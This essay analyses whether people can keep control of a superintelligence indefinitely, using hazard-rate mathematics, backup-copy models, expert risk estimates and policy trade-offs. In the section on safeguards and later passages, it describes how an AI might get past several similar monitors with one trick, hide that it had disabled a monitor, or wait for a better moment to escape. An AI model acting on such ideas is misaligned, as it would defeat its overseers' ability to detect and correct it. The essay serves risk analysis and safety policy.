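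Suppose that people have a 0.1% chance of losing control of a superintelligence every year. The chance that they still have control after n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% after 100 years, 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000 years. This chance shrinks towards zero, so they are certain to lose control eventually, even though they have only about a 10% chance of losing it in the first century.

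A constant yearly risk of losing control would have to be about 6.7% for the loss to be 99.9% likely within 100 years. At that rate, control would have an even chance of lasting ten years. The claim that people cannot keep control indefinitely gives no reason to choose 6.7%, because a yearly risk of one in a billion would also make eventual failure certain.

People have confused eventual failure with imminent failure before. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that it was "a mathematical certainty" that a nuclear war would break out in the next ten years. None did, so Snow was wrong to call it certain, though the risk may still have been large. A constant risk of war must eventually produce one, but Snow could not conclude from this that it would happen within ten years.

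Campaigners for nuclear disarmament have often illustrated this with coin flips. The chance of getting at least one head in ten flips is 99.9%. The Strategist objects that coin flips do not affect one another, whereas people react to what has just happened. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. Near misses with AI might make people more careful in the same way. Yampolskiy's point that there may be no second chance applies to a final loss of control. People can still learn from an escape they manage to stop, but only if they notice it, and a superintelligence might prevent that.

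### A risk that never reaches zero

Something that has some chance of failing every year is not certain to fail eventually if that chance falls fast enough over time.

Suppose that the risk in year t is 1/(t+1)². It is then 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third, and it never reaches zero. The chance of getting through the first year is 3/4. The chance of getting through two years is 3/4 × 8/9, or 2/3, and for three years it is 5/8. After t years it is

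(t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The chance of having avoided failure is 50.5% after 100 years, and it approaches one half without ever falling below it. The chance of never failing is therefore one half, although every year carries some risk.

A yearly risk that falls more slowly can still make eventual failure certain. If the risk in year t is 1/(t+1), so 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third, the chance of lasting t years is also 1/(t+1). Only 1% of such systems would last 99 years, and none would last forever.

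The two cases differ in the sum of their yearly risks. In the first, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on approaches about 0.64. In the second, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Failure is certain when the yearly risks sum to infinity. If the sum is finite, and no single year brings certain failure, there is some chance of lasting for ever. Ord (2023) adds in *The Lindy Effect* that this chance rises with every year that passes without a failure. In the first case, a system that has already lasted 98 years has a 99% chance of never failing.

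Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. If the probability is 1% this year and people cut it by a fifth each year, the total for all time is about 5%. If they halve it each year instead, the total is only about 2%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero, as some advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons point out.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, proved that the starting probability does not affect this conclusion. If people reduce the risk by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war is below 1. If the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, that probability goes to 1. For example, if people cut a 1% risk by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, the risk falls every year but never gets below about 0.65%, so war is certain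 in the end.

Controlling a superintelligence indefinitely would therefore require people to start well and keep making progress. If they made the AI safer for a decade and then ran out of ideas, they would face the same risk of losing control every year after that.

### Backup copies and safeguards

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, investigated how much continuing effort it takes to survive forever. They imagined something that may be destroyed in any period, such as a person's mind stored on a computer. Its owners can keep copies in different places and replace lost copies from surviving ones. If each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all N in that period is μᴺ.

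With a fixed number of copies, the hazard is constant, so the owners will eventually lose everything. To avoid this, they have to keep adding copies, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number can grow extremely slowly. Growth in proportion to the logarithm of time is enough, provided that the constant of proportionality is large enough.

Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed each year. If the owners add two copies whenever the elapsed time grows tenfold, the yearly risk of losing everything falls to a hundredth of what it was. They would need two copies in year 9, four in year 99 and only twelve in year 999,999. In year t they would need 2 × log₁₀(t+1) copies, which makes the yearly risk exactly 1/(t+1)², as in the earlier example. The number of copies must be whole, so the owners would round up, which would give them about a 73% chance of never losing everything.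 If they added only one copy for each tenfold increase in time, the yearly risk would be 1/(t+1), and they would be certain to lose everything eventually.

All this depends on the copies failing independently. If each of twelve copies has a 10% risk of failing in a given year, the chance that they all fail that year is one in a trillion. But if there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys every copy, the total risk is about 0.1%, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared causes to be the main danger in practice. Some come from the backup system itself, which might fail to notice that a copy is missing. The owners can deal with those by running several independent backup systems, and more systems to replace any that fail. Other shared causes come from outside, and the most extreme is that matter may one day become too unstable to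 store information. If the shared risk never falls towards zero, surviving for ever is impossible.

Safeguards on an AI resemble backup copies in some ways. Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses one escape attempt in ten. If they miss attempts independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. Engineers can also repair a broken monitor while the others keep working, and add more monitors over the years. So control could in principle last much longer than any single safeguard.

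The comparison is weakest where the AI is trying to escape, because a superintelligence, unlike an earthquake, might look for a weakness that all the copies share. The same trick could get past three monitors built from similar language models, so adding a fourth of the same kind would give little extra protection. An AI that had disabled one monitor could also hide this from the engineers who would otherwise repair it.

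Having more systems can also raise the risk. The owners of the copies lose everything only if every copy fails, but people lose control of a superintelligence (event X) if even one escapes. A thousand superintelligences, each with an independent 0.1% risk of escaping in a given year, have a 63% chance of producing at least one escape that year. As the number of superintelligences grows, the risk from each must fall to keep the total risk constant. But people could use some of these systems to guard the others, so the total risk need not rise in step with the number.

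### Reasons for the risk to fall

Large systems do not always fail more often than small ones. Hamilton (2026) gives the example of blue whales, which have far more cells than people and can live longer. If every whale cell were as likely to turn cancerous as a human one, whales would die of cancer before they were fully grown. They do not, probably because they evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton wonders whether larger AI models will show a similar improvement.

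Computers can correct errors extremely well. Suppose each bit of a stored file has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. Suppose instead that the computer stores five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. This fails only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. If flips are independent and the resetting always works, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

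Some people infer from this that advanced AI could keep goals and institutions stable for very long periods. Human institutions drift because their members die, and their successors forget or reinterpret what the founders wanted. An institution run by AI systems could store its original goals exactly, check new systems against them and restore any that had changed. It could also keep copies in distant places in case of a local disaster. If a superintelligence initially accepted human control, the same methods might help it keep accepting it, in which case the risk would be concentrated in the early years.

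This argument is a good answer to the idea that everything must decay eventually, but preserving a goal is much easier than choosing the right one. If developers made a mistake in the goal, error correction would preserve the mistake too. An AI could keep the words "obey the elected government" intact for a million years and still have to decide what they mean when two governments claim to have won an election. An institution that nobody can change may already be out of people's control, even if it does what its founders wanted.

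Tests of today's AI agents provide some evidence about how hazards change during a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares agents' success on tasks with how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard explained the results well, meaning that an agent seemed equally likely to fail in every minute that a person would need for the task. Hamilton then fitted a curve that allows the hazard to rise or fall, and found that it fell as the task went on for every model tested, and for people too. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

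How fast the hazard falls depends on a number, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls faster the smaller k is. Ord gives values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The next table shows the chance of success that the curve implies for somebody with an even chance of completing a one-hour task:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
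|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 hours | Practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% |

A falling hazard greatly improves the chance of success on long tasks, but in all three columns that chance still approaches zero as tasks get longer, because the hazards fall too slowly for their sum to be finite. Hamilton also found that more powerful models had lower hazards overall, but found no clear relation between k and model size.

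These figures are weak evidence about control. The failures are unfinished or botched tasks, not escapes. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the data cannot separate the effects of time and difficulty. The extremes are also very uncertain. Ord notes that another curve fits the data about equally well, yet implies that agents can handle tasks 20 times as long with 99% reliability. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell such curves apart when only one task in 10,000 fails. Anyone forecasting the control of a superintelligence needs to know about much rarer failures and has no data.

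### Reasons for it to stay the same or rise

Yampolskiy expects the gap between AI and people to widen, and a widening gap would support his forecast much better than the word "indefinitely" does. If the yearly risk of losing control started at 0.1% and doubled every year, people would have a 28% chance of keeping control for ten years and would be certain to lose it by the eleventh. A risk that kept doubling would make loss of control nearly certain within the century, however small it was at the start.

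The risk would have to keep rising, though. A more capable AI is more dangerous if it tries to escape, but people can also use capable AI to find flaws in their safeguards. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. The risk might also stop growing if governments prevented companies from building anything more capable, or if further intelligence stopped giving an AI much advantage over its guards.

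Self-modification is another reason to expect trouble later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) accepts that restricting what an AI does is a valid way to make a fixed system safe, but calls it incomplete for a system that can change how it learns. Such a system might behave well now while altering itself in a way that prevents people from correcting it later. A company that counted only harmful acts would record none that year, even though the risk in later years had risen. The paper recommends protecting an AI's "teachability", its capacity to learn from later correction, as well as checking that it complies now.

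Ellen develops this worry in *Designing for perpetual control*. He imagines a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world and never needs people to keep it running. It can change in a vast number of ways, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of them are safe. Given enough time, he asks, won't it end up on an unsafe path? Engineers can add mechanisms that correct unwanted changes, but he thinks complex evolutionary processes would defeat those mechanisms. In his view, the machine would gradually lose its ability to run as its makers intended, much as a perpetual motion machine loses energy to its surroundings.

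The machine need not change at random, so it matters less that only a small fraction of possible changes are safe. Hardly any arrangements of a car's parts produce a working car, yet mechanics take cars apart and reassemble them every day. The risk depends on the chance that an unsafe change gets past the correction mechanisms, and on whether that chance shrinks over time. Ellen claims that correction would not work, which is the premise Landry's argument needs, but the post does not prove it.

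A friend of Ellen's, whom he quotes in a footnote, argues that people would have to align the first artificial general intelligence, then a better one, then a better one still, and finds it incredible that none of these attempts would ever fail. The friend is right if the risk stays the same. At 10% per generation, the chance of success falls below 10% after 22 generations. But if each generation helps to align the next, and this halves the risk each time, an initial risk of 10% leaves about an 81% chance that no generation ever goes wrong. The chance of eventual failure therefore depends on how the risk changes between generations as well as on how many there are.

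A reader of the post fairly objected that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the argument that endless change makes disaster inevitable seems to apply to people controlling themselves too. One possible answer is that people, unlike machines, need air, water and food however much their ideas change, which limits how far they can drift from what keeps them alive.

Ellen calls the perpetual learning machine an idealisation, since no machine can outlast the universe, and expects the real process to take "hundreds of years", a shorter span than the title of his post suggests. If the yearly risk is constant and the chance of extinction within 300 years is 50%, the chance in the first 100 years is about 21%. That chance is lower if the damage has to build up before it kills anyone.

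He also calls it a "nitpick" to object that nobody can be 100% certain that something is impossible. He writes that if other researchers verified an impossibility argument and found its premises sound, this should be enough to move resources from trying to control such machines to stopping their development. He is right that the last fraction of a per cent of doubt should not delay people, since they act on much less than certainty. But the doubts about how the hazard changes over time are much larger, and they affect whether the premises are sound.

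### When nobody knows the rate

When the hazard rate is unknown, using an average of the plausible values can be badly wrong over long periods.

Suppose someone thinks control has a constant yearly risk of failure that is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. Control has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years at the first rate and a 99% chance at the second, so its overall chance is about 50%. It would be a mistake to average the rates instead of the chances of survival. The average rate is about 0.5% a year, which would give control less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. In the long run, almost all the cases in which control lasts are ones where the rate was low all along.

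Each year without a failure is also evidence that the rate is low. Someone who began with even odds on the higher and lower rates and then saw 100 years without a loss of control should put the chance of the higher rate at about 27%. Their estimate of the next year's risk would fall from about 0.5% to 0.27%, even though the AI and its safeguards had not become any safer.

Ord uses this to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things that have already lasted a long time to last longer. A book that has been in print for 300 years, for instance, will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. People often suppose that the older item must have become more robust, but we may simply have learned that it was robust from the start. Ord also works out what happens if every constant rate between zero and some maximum, K, is equally likely. The chance of lasting t years is then

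(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

where e is about 2.718. If the maximum is 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 10%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1%. Using the average rate of 0.5% instead would give about 0.7% for 1,000 years and practically nothing for 10,000. Control would still fail eventually, but it would probably take far longer than the average rate suggests.

Years without an escape are much weaker evidence of safety if an AI might be waiting for a better opportunity. A prisoner who plans to break out during the annual staff party will give the guards no trouble before then. Twenty-nine years without an escape would not help us rule out a risk that stays close to zero for 30 years and then jumps. The reassuring calculation works only if the risk is constant or changes slowly and predictably.

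Not knowing the rate doesn't make the near future safe either. In the example with even odds, people have about a 32% chance of losing control within the first century, almost all of it from the possibility that the rate is 1% a year. That risk is serious, but far from near-certain. Even a little doubt about the rate makes a credence of 99.9% hard to justify. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the rate is 10% a year, but gives a 1% chance to its being 0.1%. The higher rate would almost guarantee a loss of control within 100 years, but their overall credence in that outcome should be only about 99.1%.

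### No proof of safety, but no minimum risk

Inferring "this system will certainly fail" from "nobody can prove this system safe" requires a minimum yearly risk above zero, or at least yearly risks that sum to infinity. Ord shows that if we know the hazard rate is above some fixed positive number, the chance of survival eventually falls almost as fast as it would with a known constant rate, and a long record of survival stops improving the outlook.

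The theorems about programs do not supply such a number. For example, nobody can currently prove that the Goldbach version of HaltHarm is safe, but if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will never harm anyone and its risk is zero in every year. Lacking a proof leaves us uncertain, but it does not make the program more likely to do harm next year.

The error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues allow must be positive but can be arbitrarily small, so it sets no minimum risk. If people can make the error rate as low as they like, they can aim for 1/4 this year, 1/9 next year, 1/16 the year after and so on, and have an even chance of never making an error. Starting lower would give them much better odds. It is doubtful that they could keep this up against a superintelligence, because every improvement costs money and competitors may not wait. Those are reasons to expect a high yearly risk,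 but estimating how high would require evidence about companies and machines.

Physics may also set a minimum risk. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that any finite precaution will fail to prevent some random events, such as somebody's head spontaneously tunnelling away from their body. If a similar accident could disable every safeguard on an AI at once, and its probability never fell, people would be certain to lose control given unlimited time. But an event that rare would be no reason to expect them to lose control even in the next billion years.

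## What is left if the argument fails, and what turns on the number

Doubt about an impossibility argument limits how confident someone can be that we will lose control of AI. The limit depends on the residual probability, which is the chance of losing control if the argument fails. Someone who sets this probability at 0.2 needs a reason for not choosing 0.02 or 0.9, and that reason can't be the impossibility argument.

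### Four ways to survive

One approach is to list the ways in which things could go well and estimate how likely each is to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
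- Oversight: some powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They compare this to tossing four weighted coins in turn, where humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The chance of destruction is the product of the four stories' chances of failure, each estimated assuming that the earlier stories have failed. This assumption matters because one cause can make several stories fail. For example, if companies are racing too hard to accept a ban, they will probably also skimp on oversight.

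The table shows the chance of success that five imaginary readers give each story. The last column leaves out the two plateaus, so it gives the chance of destruction once extremely powerful AI exists.

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Destroyed, given powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
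| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They put the chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, although the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every story faces serious obstacles, and conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

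These are estimates of destruction, not of X, the loss of control. The last column is the relevant one because X presupposes that somebody builds a superintelligence, but it is too low in one respect. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of all meaningful choice as destruction, but they exclude "mere loss of control". In some of their alignment stories, AI rules the Earth and people survive in a kind of wildlife refuge, which counts as X but not as destruction.

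In another respect the column is too high for a forecast about this century, because the paper considers a few thousand years. Its case against oversight relies on that length, because every safety technique depends at some point on a fallible person or switch, and small risks add up over millennia. This is close to the argument that control cannot last indefinitely, so a reader who assumes that argument has failed should not count it again here. Cappelen and colleagues also make the more practical point that even if AI helps to make AI safer, new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards against them, and each such gap is dangerous. This could be true even if every impossibility argument fails.

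The method therefore allows residual probabilities from about 1% to more than 80%. It can't determine which is right, but it shows readers which judgements about alignment and oversight their chosen figure depends on.

### Estimates from 2026

Another approach is to borrow the estimates of people who work on the problem. Many of them gave figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving (formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

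The latest survey to ask a panel of experts for probabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked separately about a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
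| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated |
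| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | AI killing over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress is slow until 2030 |
| The same | 10% | The same | By 2100, if progress is rapid until 2030 |

Few of these figures can be compared directly. Williams's 70% is conditional on governments doing nothing, while Hubinger's estimate has no such condition. The choice of event matters just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. An event could count as a catastrophe if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

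None of the figures is a measurement, because nobody can count how often superintelligences have escaped. Axios quotes Hinton as saying that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls the probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch. The time frames are also easily misreported. Shendruk, for example, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

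Shendruk is right that these numbers lack the kind of data behind a weather forecast, but they still express people's credences, and people have to decide what to do about AI with or without data. Her criticism applies most to the most precise figures, because a probability with eight nines needs far better evidence than the hunch that may be behind "about 10%".

Disagreement among experts also shows how little the evidence settles. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 1,321 AI researchers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The 241 language models that answered the same question agreed much more closely, with an average of 10.2%. But language models learn from what people write, so their agreement may only reflect published figures.

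In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. Answers also depend on the question. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Existential threats did not dominate the replies, which the team did not treat as predictions.

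The estimate closest to X comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and uses the group's estimate that its probability is 75% if companies develop AI at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds an economic model in which the probability of catastrophe is the same 75% if developers race, but 5.8% if they all follow a common rule.

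These outputs depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate how the chance of losing control of a superintelligence that could be controlled depends on what people do, which a single residual probability hides. If a reader has a credence of 0.3 in an impossibility argument that would make X certain, a residual probability of 75% gives an overall probability of about 82%, and a residual probability of 5.8% gives about 34%. With a credence of 0.95, the results are about 99% and 95%. The more someone doubts the argument, the more their forecast depends on how carefully people behave.

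### Losing control without catastrophe

Most published estimates concern extinction or mass death, so using them for X requires a view on how often a loss of control would lead to either. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes loss of control from mass death. According to Axios, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless they first find more reliable ways of aligning it, but he says only that most people "could die" as a result. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. His expectation depends on how people build the AI, so he is not claiming that control is impossible.

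Someone who suspects that permanent control is impossible in principle can consistently give a modest probability of catastrophe. They might think there is an 80% chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century, a 70% chance that people then lose control of it before 2100, and a 40% chance that this leads to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 22%, and if they give equal weight to that estimate and to forecasters with good records who say 2%, their final figure is about 12%.

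Each step leaves room for their suspicion to be correct. Control that can't last forever might still last beyond this century, and people might notice the danger and stop building. An AI that nobody controls might also have little reason to harm anyone. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of one that cares only about obscure mathematics. But they warn that most goals require resources people also need, and that an AI may resist control even if it is otherwise indifferent to people. They also think companies would respond to a harmless but useless AI by building another they could exploit.

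This gap also affects how to read a high residual probability. Someone might put the chance of losing control at 90% because they expect people to gradually hand over decisions to systems that decide better. That forecast is about politics and convenience and has little to do with machines killing people.

### Whether to build it

The exact credence affects a decision about whether to build a superintelligence only if it is near the limit of what the decision-maker would accept. Axios gives the example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hardly anyone would board. By that standard, 11% would lead to the same decision as 44%, 96% or 99.999999%.

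Many people have argued for restraint without claiming that control is impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its proposed treaty partly with a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing progress, citing a "real risk" that AI would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

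But people differ in how much risk they will accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey that asked national security experts how high the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to be before they stopped pushing for American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the probability had already reached that threshold. The others presumably either accepted a higher risk or thought the risk was lower. Someone who would accept a 50% risk in return for cures and wealth would accept a 44% risk but not a 96% one.

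The credence also matters when not building means that a rival builds first. A government might think that its own careful project has a 44% chance of losing control and a rival's careless one a 75% chance. If it could prevent the rival's project by finishing first, it would have a reason to race, even though 44% is terrible. But if every project has a 99.999999% chance of losing control, finishing first achieves nothing. An impossibility argument therefore weakens the motive for racing much more than an ordinary high estimate does.

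Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for choosing a strategy than the overall probability. The economic model of racing shows why. If the full-speed risk is 75%, a common rule reduces it to 5.8%, and if it is 25%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%. Coordination therefore lowers the risk by 69 or 21 percentage points, and both are very large improvements.

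Credence in the impossibility argument, as opposed to credence in X, affects how long a pause should last. If control is possible but nobody yet knows how to achieve it, a pause gives researchers time to find out. If control is impossible, a pause only postpones losing it, and the only lasting remedy is never to build a superintelligence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in the world from the danger of training a stronger one. The second depends on how far developers advance, not how fast, so slowing down would not reduce it unless people used the time to learn. A ban on building a superintelligence until its developers can show it is controllable would work either way, because it would end when someone succeeded and last forever if nobody could.

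### Whether control research is worth funding

The difference between two very high probabilities of losing control can matter a great deal for funding. At 96%, people have a 4% chance of keeping control. At 99.999999%, they have one chance in a hundred million, about four million times smaller.

The value of research, though, depends on how much it could change the outcome, and it can change nothing if control is impossible. Suppose a programme would halve a residual probability of 0.2, so that the chance of losing control of a controllable superintelligence fell from 20% to 10%. The next table shows how much this would reduce the overall probability of losing control, and the expected number of lives saved if a loss of control would kill 8 billion people.

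| Credence in X before the research | Chance that the impossibility argument fails | Reduction in the probability of X | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 70% | 7 percentage points | About 560 million |
| 96% | 5.2% | 0.52 percentage points | About 42 million |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 800 million | 10 |

At 96% credence that control is impossible, research of this quality would still be worth almost any budget, and the case for it is stronger at 44%. At 99.999999%, the money would do more good almost anywhere else, including in a campaign to prevent anyone from building the machine. A reader who rounds 96% up to "certain" could therefore make a very serious mistake about funding research, though not about whether to build the machine.

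The value of research depends on how the headline figure is derived as well as on the figure itself. Someone could also reach 99.999999% with a residual probability of 0.99 and a one-in-a-million chance that the impossibility argument fails. Halving the residual probability would then save about 4,000 lives in expectation instead of 10. A person who expects disaster mainly because companies are careless has more reason to fund remedies than one who expects it because of the impossibility argument.

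### Whether a proof would change policy

The essay *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* considers what would follow from a proof that people could not align a superintelligence, meaning that they could not make it value humans enough. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and calculated that it would not. The essay imagines that they had found that it would. Governments would have had to secure the world's uranium, watch for enrichment plants and punish anyone who tried to build a bomb. That world would have been frightening, but people might have survived in it. Without the calculation, they would have died at the first test. The essay proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible.

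Its author thinks a proof would persuade people much more than a warning that the problem is very hard. Politicians can dismiss warnings as science fiction, but a senator with a proof could ask a chief executive at a hearing why the company was still building something nobody could ever guarantee to control. In the imagined hearing, however, the senator goes straight from the lack of a guarantee to "Human control will ultimately end." A well-briefed executive could accept the proof and deny that conclusion.

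One commenter replies with the burden-of-proof argument again, saying that people already know enough. An uncontrolled reaction will burn the atmosphere unless somebody finds a way to contain it, and nobody has, so nobody should start one. The commenter therefore considers it "largely irrelevant" whether containment is possible in principle.

The same commenter doubts that a proof would have the political effect its supporters hope for. It would have to rest on assumptions about superintelligence, and the executive could say that the company's system does not meet them. Another commenter points out that learning such a proof of safety is impossible won't deter people who are willing to launch an AI without one, especially if they are 99.9% certain that it is safe. And if governments did insist on proof before any launch, campaigners would already have most of what they want.

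The sceptics are more convincing about existing theorems, which establish only that no general test or guarantee is possible. A proof that every attempt at control must fail would give each competitor a reason to stop even if the others continued, though its effect would still depend on whether people accepted its assumptions. Another comment compares the situation with economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that supply can equal demand in every market at once under demanding conditions. Some readers took this as a reason to trust real markets, while others drew the opposite conclusion because real markets do not meet those conditions.

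### Despair and false hope

A common worry is that near-certainty about losing control discourages the people who might prevent the disaster. Someone who believes the chance of keeping control is one in a hundred million has little reason to spend a career on it. If the true chance is 4%, a bad estimate has deprived the field of that person's work. But people who despair of control need not despair of survival, because the estimate is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, which may not happen. Yampolskiy himself concludes that people should not build one.

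The reply is that false hope is dangerous too, because it encourages companies to build. The ignition essay would also award its prize for a proof that alignment is possible, but it warns that such a proof could create false security before anyone knew how to align an AI. Knowing that something can be done may also speed up attempts to do it. The essay notes that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

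Cappelen and colleagues describe how even successful safety work could backfire. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. They conclude that much safety research has a hidden downside, because it makes a ban less likely.

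Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. The destruction of a city would be a certain loss, and it might not lead to a ban. Cars kill over a million people a year and have not been banned. They also note that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. A company that stopped an attack and published full details could save the city and still warn the world. If the company hid the attack, people would feel falsely secure and get no warning.

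Near-certainty and false hope therefore cause different mistakes, and the kind of research matters as much as the amount. Tests that reveal when an AI is deceiving its developers would help people control it if control is possible, and would strengthen the case for stopping development if it is not. A safeguard that only makes today's products easier to sell could speed up development without showing whether it would work on a superintelligence.
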